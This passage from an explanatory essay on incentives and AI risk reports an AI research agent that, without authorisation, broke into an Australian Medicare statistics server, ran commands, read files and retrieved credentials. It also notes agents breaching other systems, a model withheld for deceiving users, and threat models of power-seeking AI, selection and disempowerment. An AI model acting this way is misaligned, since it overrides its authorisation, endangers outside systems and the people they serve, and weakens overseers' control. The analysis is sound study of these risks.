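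Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is part of the explanation, but they think self-deception and habit matter more. Inventors have often harmed themselves with things they believed were safe. Thomas Midgley, for example, promoted lead as safe and got lead poisoning from it. People in AI have also grown used to extraordinary risks. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, which is at least 10,000 times as high.

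According to the supplement, some researchers now justify their work by saying that China would otherwise get there first, but OpenAI's founders did not give this reason when they started. If so, rivalry may sometimes be an excuse found later. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are guessing about other people's minds. Self-deception and incentives are also hard to separate, since a well-paid engineer has a financial motive to believe that the work is safe.

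Better evidence of danger might stop people who are fooling themselves, but people who already see the danger and feel trapped need a rule that also stops their rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, which would be a very strict rule of this kind.

Their conclusion about motives depends on the claim that alignment is practically impossible with anything like today's methods, which many researchers don't accept. If alignment is difficult but a few more years of work would make success much more likely, rushing could decide the outcome, and so could the motives for rushing. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on this second view.

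### Incentives inside the case for rogue AI

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats incentives as part of the argument about misalignment. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he divides the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, in shortened form | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
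| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

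Multiplying the six gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The second premise is entirely about incentives. The fourth is partly about them, because a dangerous system has to be in use before it can do this kind of damage, and Carlsmith lists competition and externalities among the reasons people might deploy one. If a common rule halved the probabilities of both premises, the total would fall from about 5 percent to 1.3 percent without any progress on alignment. If researchers made safe systems as easy to build as dangerous ones, the third premise would fail and the total would drop to zero, however strong the competition. On this account, the catastrophe requires both incentives and misalignment, so weakening either would reduce the risk.

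The exact figures are only one person's judgements. Soares has objected that splitting an argument into many steps tends to make its conclusion look less likely than it is, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100 percent. The calculation also covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves, and leaves out what people might do with obedient ones.

### If AI is a normal technology

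Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the "rogue human" article, developed a more optimistic position with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Organisations need time to rearrange their work around a new technology, and they usually want proof that it is reliable before trusting it with anything important.

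During those decades, ordinary incentives can make the technology safer. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, a cautious company, outlasted less careful competitors. Uber sold its self-driving unit two years after its fatal 2018 crash. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see races as a problem for regulators in each industry, who already know how to deal with dangerous products.

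They also think that much of the defence against misuse belongs outside the AI model. A model that writes a polite email has no information about whether it will go to a colleague or a scam victim, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. They prefer many overlapping protections of this kind, which they call resilience, to limiting powerful AI to a few organisations. Concentrating it that way could make one failure or abuse of power much more damaging.

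Some recent evidence fits this view. Ordinary security measures would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency saw in autumn 2026. In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model tended to deceive users, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. Few customers want a deceptive assistant, so withholding the model made sense both commercially and for safety.

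But AI companies haven't needed decades to rearrange their work around AI. If it speeds up their research enough, dangerous models could arrive long before the rest of the economy has adapted. Ordinary incentives to prevent a disaster are also weak when it would cost more than the company is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where the Pentagon has told its officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

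Their position therefore seems strongest for products that companies sell to the public. It doesn't contradict the incentive claim, since they agree that people respond to incentives, and they expect customers, courts and regulators to create good ones.

### Catastrophe without malice or malfunction

Competition could also produce dangerous AI through many small decisions, without anyone taking a large risk. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks applies the theory of evolution to AI. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass on traits, and traits that affect how widely something spreads. AI systems meet all three conditions, because they differ from one another, developers base new systems on old ones, and companies copy whatever works best.

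Hendrycks fears that some of the traits that help an AI system spread will also make it hard to control. Suppose 5 percent of the AI agents in an industry act without waiting for human approval. They finish work sooner, so with each new generation companies adopt them 1.2 times as readily as the others. After 16 generations they make up about half of all agents, and after 32 about 95 percent. Nobody has decided that agents in general should stop waiting for approval, and each agent does what its owner bought it to do.

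The result depends entirely on the advantage of 1.2. If a law required every agent to wait for approval of risky actions, or if customers paid more for agents that did, the advantage could disappear or even reverse. People have selected for obedience before, by breeding dogs over thousands of years. Hendrycks replies that a company under competitive pressure can't choose as freely as a dog breeder, because it may go out of business if it picks obedience over performance. So the strength of the argument depends on how much obedience and performance conflict, which probably differs from one kind of work to another.

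*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require AI systems to seek power. Institutions look after people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. A government that raised nearly all its revenue from AI companies would lose little by ignoring its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore theirs.

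Each step could make sense to the person who takes it. A firm replaces staff with AI because its competitors have lower costs, and an official uses AI advice because it is better than the alternative. As people lose economic power, they find it harder to win political protection, which makes further losses more likely.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI could weaken those institutions too, by replacing the people who run them and shaping what voters read. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no country has come close to replacing most human work.

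If this account is right, solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because people as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner. A rule that slowed automation might help, but it would have to cover far more than the few frontier developers.

### What 272 experts thought

None of these arguments settles how likely each danger is, so Saeri, Graham and colleagues put the question to 272 specialists from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

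The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe with current practices | With practical precautions |
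|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Misalignment | outside the top five | about 17% | 9% |

On average, the experts rated competition as severe as misuse but less likely to end in catastrophe. They gave competition and misalignment about the same chance of catastrophe. Their estimate of the risk from competition also fell by one of the largest amounts when they assumed that people took precautions, which is encouraging for proponents of a common rule. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only vaguely, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

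The order of the risks means little. The 95 percent intervals for competition (12.0 to 21.6 percent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 percent) overlap a great deal. The categories overlap too. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, and a race does harm mainly by making other dangers more likely. An expert who imagined a company rushing out a misaligned model could have counted the same disaster in three categories.

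"Catastrophic" also has an unusually broad meaning here. It includes a million deaths, but also $100 billion in financial losses, which a single bad hurricane can exceed. These percentages are therefore not estimates of the chance of extinction, or of the far larger disasters that most of the other authors discuss.

The respondents may worry more than most people. Some volunteered, and each rated only the subjects they claimed to know, which they may have chosen because those subjects alarmed them. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Of the 272 respondents, 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When all 272 could pick three main concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, and competition wasn't in the top five.

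The survey is good evidence that concern about races is common among specialists, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous races are because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model the harmless research task of finding out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such tasks train its models to find and analyse public information.

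The model had trouble finding the figure. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It then ran commands, read internal files, retrieved login credentials and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, and says the model was looking for the original figure throughout.

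People had made several choices that allowed this to happen. OpenAI had connected the model to the live internet without the full safeguards of its public products, and its monitoring did not alert anyone in time. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, had left it open to this kind of attack.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. It says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff to review it. The company could have taken these precautions before June. It may have skipped them to save money or time, or because training on the live web gives better results. It may also not have expected a model to break into a website over a question about skin cream. The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, which makes that explanation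 somewhat less likely, but the published accounts don't connect those warnings with the decision to go without these precautions.

Australia's government learned of the breach in September because of several separate delays:

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet found the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew, but did not tell Australia |
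| 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours | OpenAI's email lay unread in an inbox for tips from the public |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia investigated before the prime minister's office heard |

OpenAI found the breach only because it started checking old training and evaluation runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. It had billions of runs to search, so some of the first delay is understandable.

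The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI said it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. Yet the email it sent reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while its public statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved some. In the meantime, the flaw remained open to anyone else who found it. Australians bore that risk, which a short warning would have reduced.

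OpenAI was also preparing to launch its Astra model during those weeks, so it had a reason to avoid bad news. But outsiders could not tell a slow investigation from a wish to hide something. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*. It also conceded to Australian lawmakers on 6 October that it had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

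The breach partly supports the fear of rogue AI, because nobody told the model to break into anything and it did so when the permitted route failed. A more capable system that behaved this way could do great damage during an ordinary task. But the model was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, by means OpenAI had not authorised, so it fits the usual definition of misalignment only loosely. OpenAI could also still stop the model and change its training.

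We can also see the breach as the result of human incentives. OpenAI stood to gain a better model, and it exposed other people's computers to an experimental one without asking them, which makes it similar to the landlord with the leaking boiler. The comparison with the tired lorry driver would fit only if OpenAI had wanted to be more careful but feared falling behind, and no published evidence shows this. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that this particular problem didn't need a rule for all companies. But Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, so the companies may share a cause, such as pressure to move fast or inexperience with a new kind of danger.

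Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would also have helped, since a properly secured website would have kept the model out.

Australia's planned response doesn't depend on deciding why an AI caused harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could punish companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Officials also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm their model caused. As described, the offence would depend on the company's precautions, so a prosecutor might not need to show that anyone wanted the harm or that the model had goals of its own.

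A court would still have to decide what was reasonable in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach showed everyone what such agents could do. It would need to know what OpenAI's staff expected, what precautions they considered and why they did not adopt them. The government has not released its full review of the incident. Reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly.
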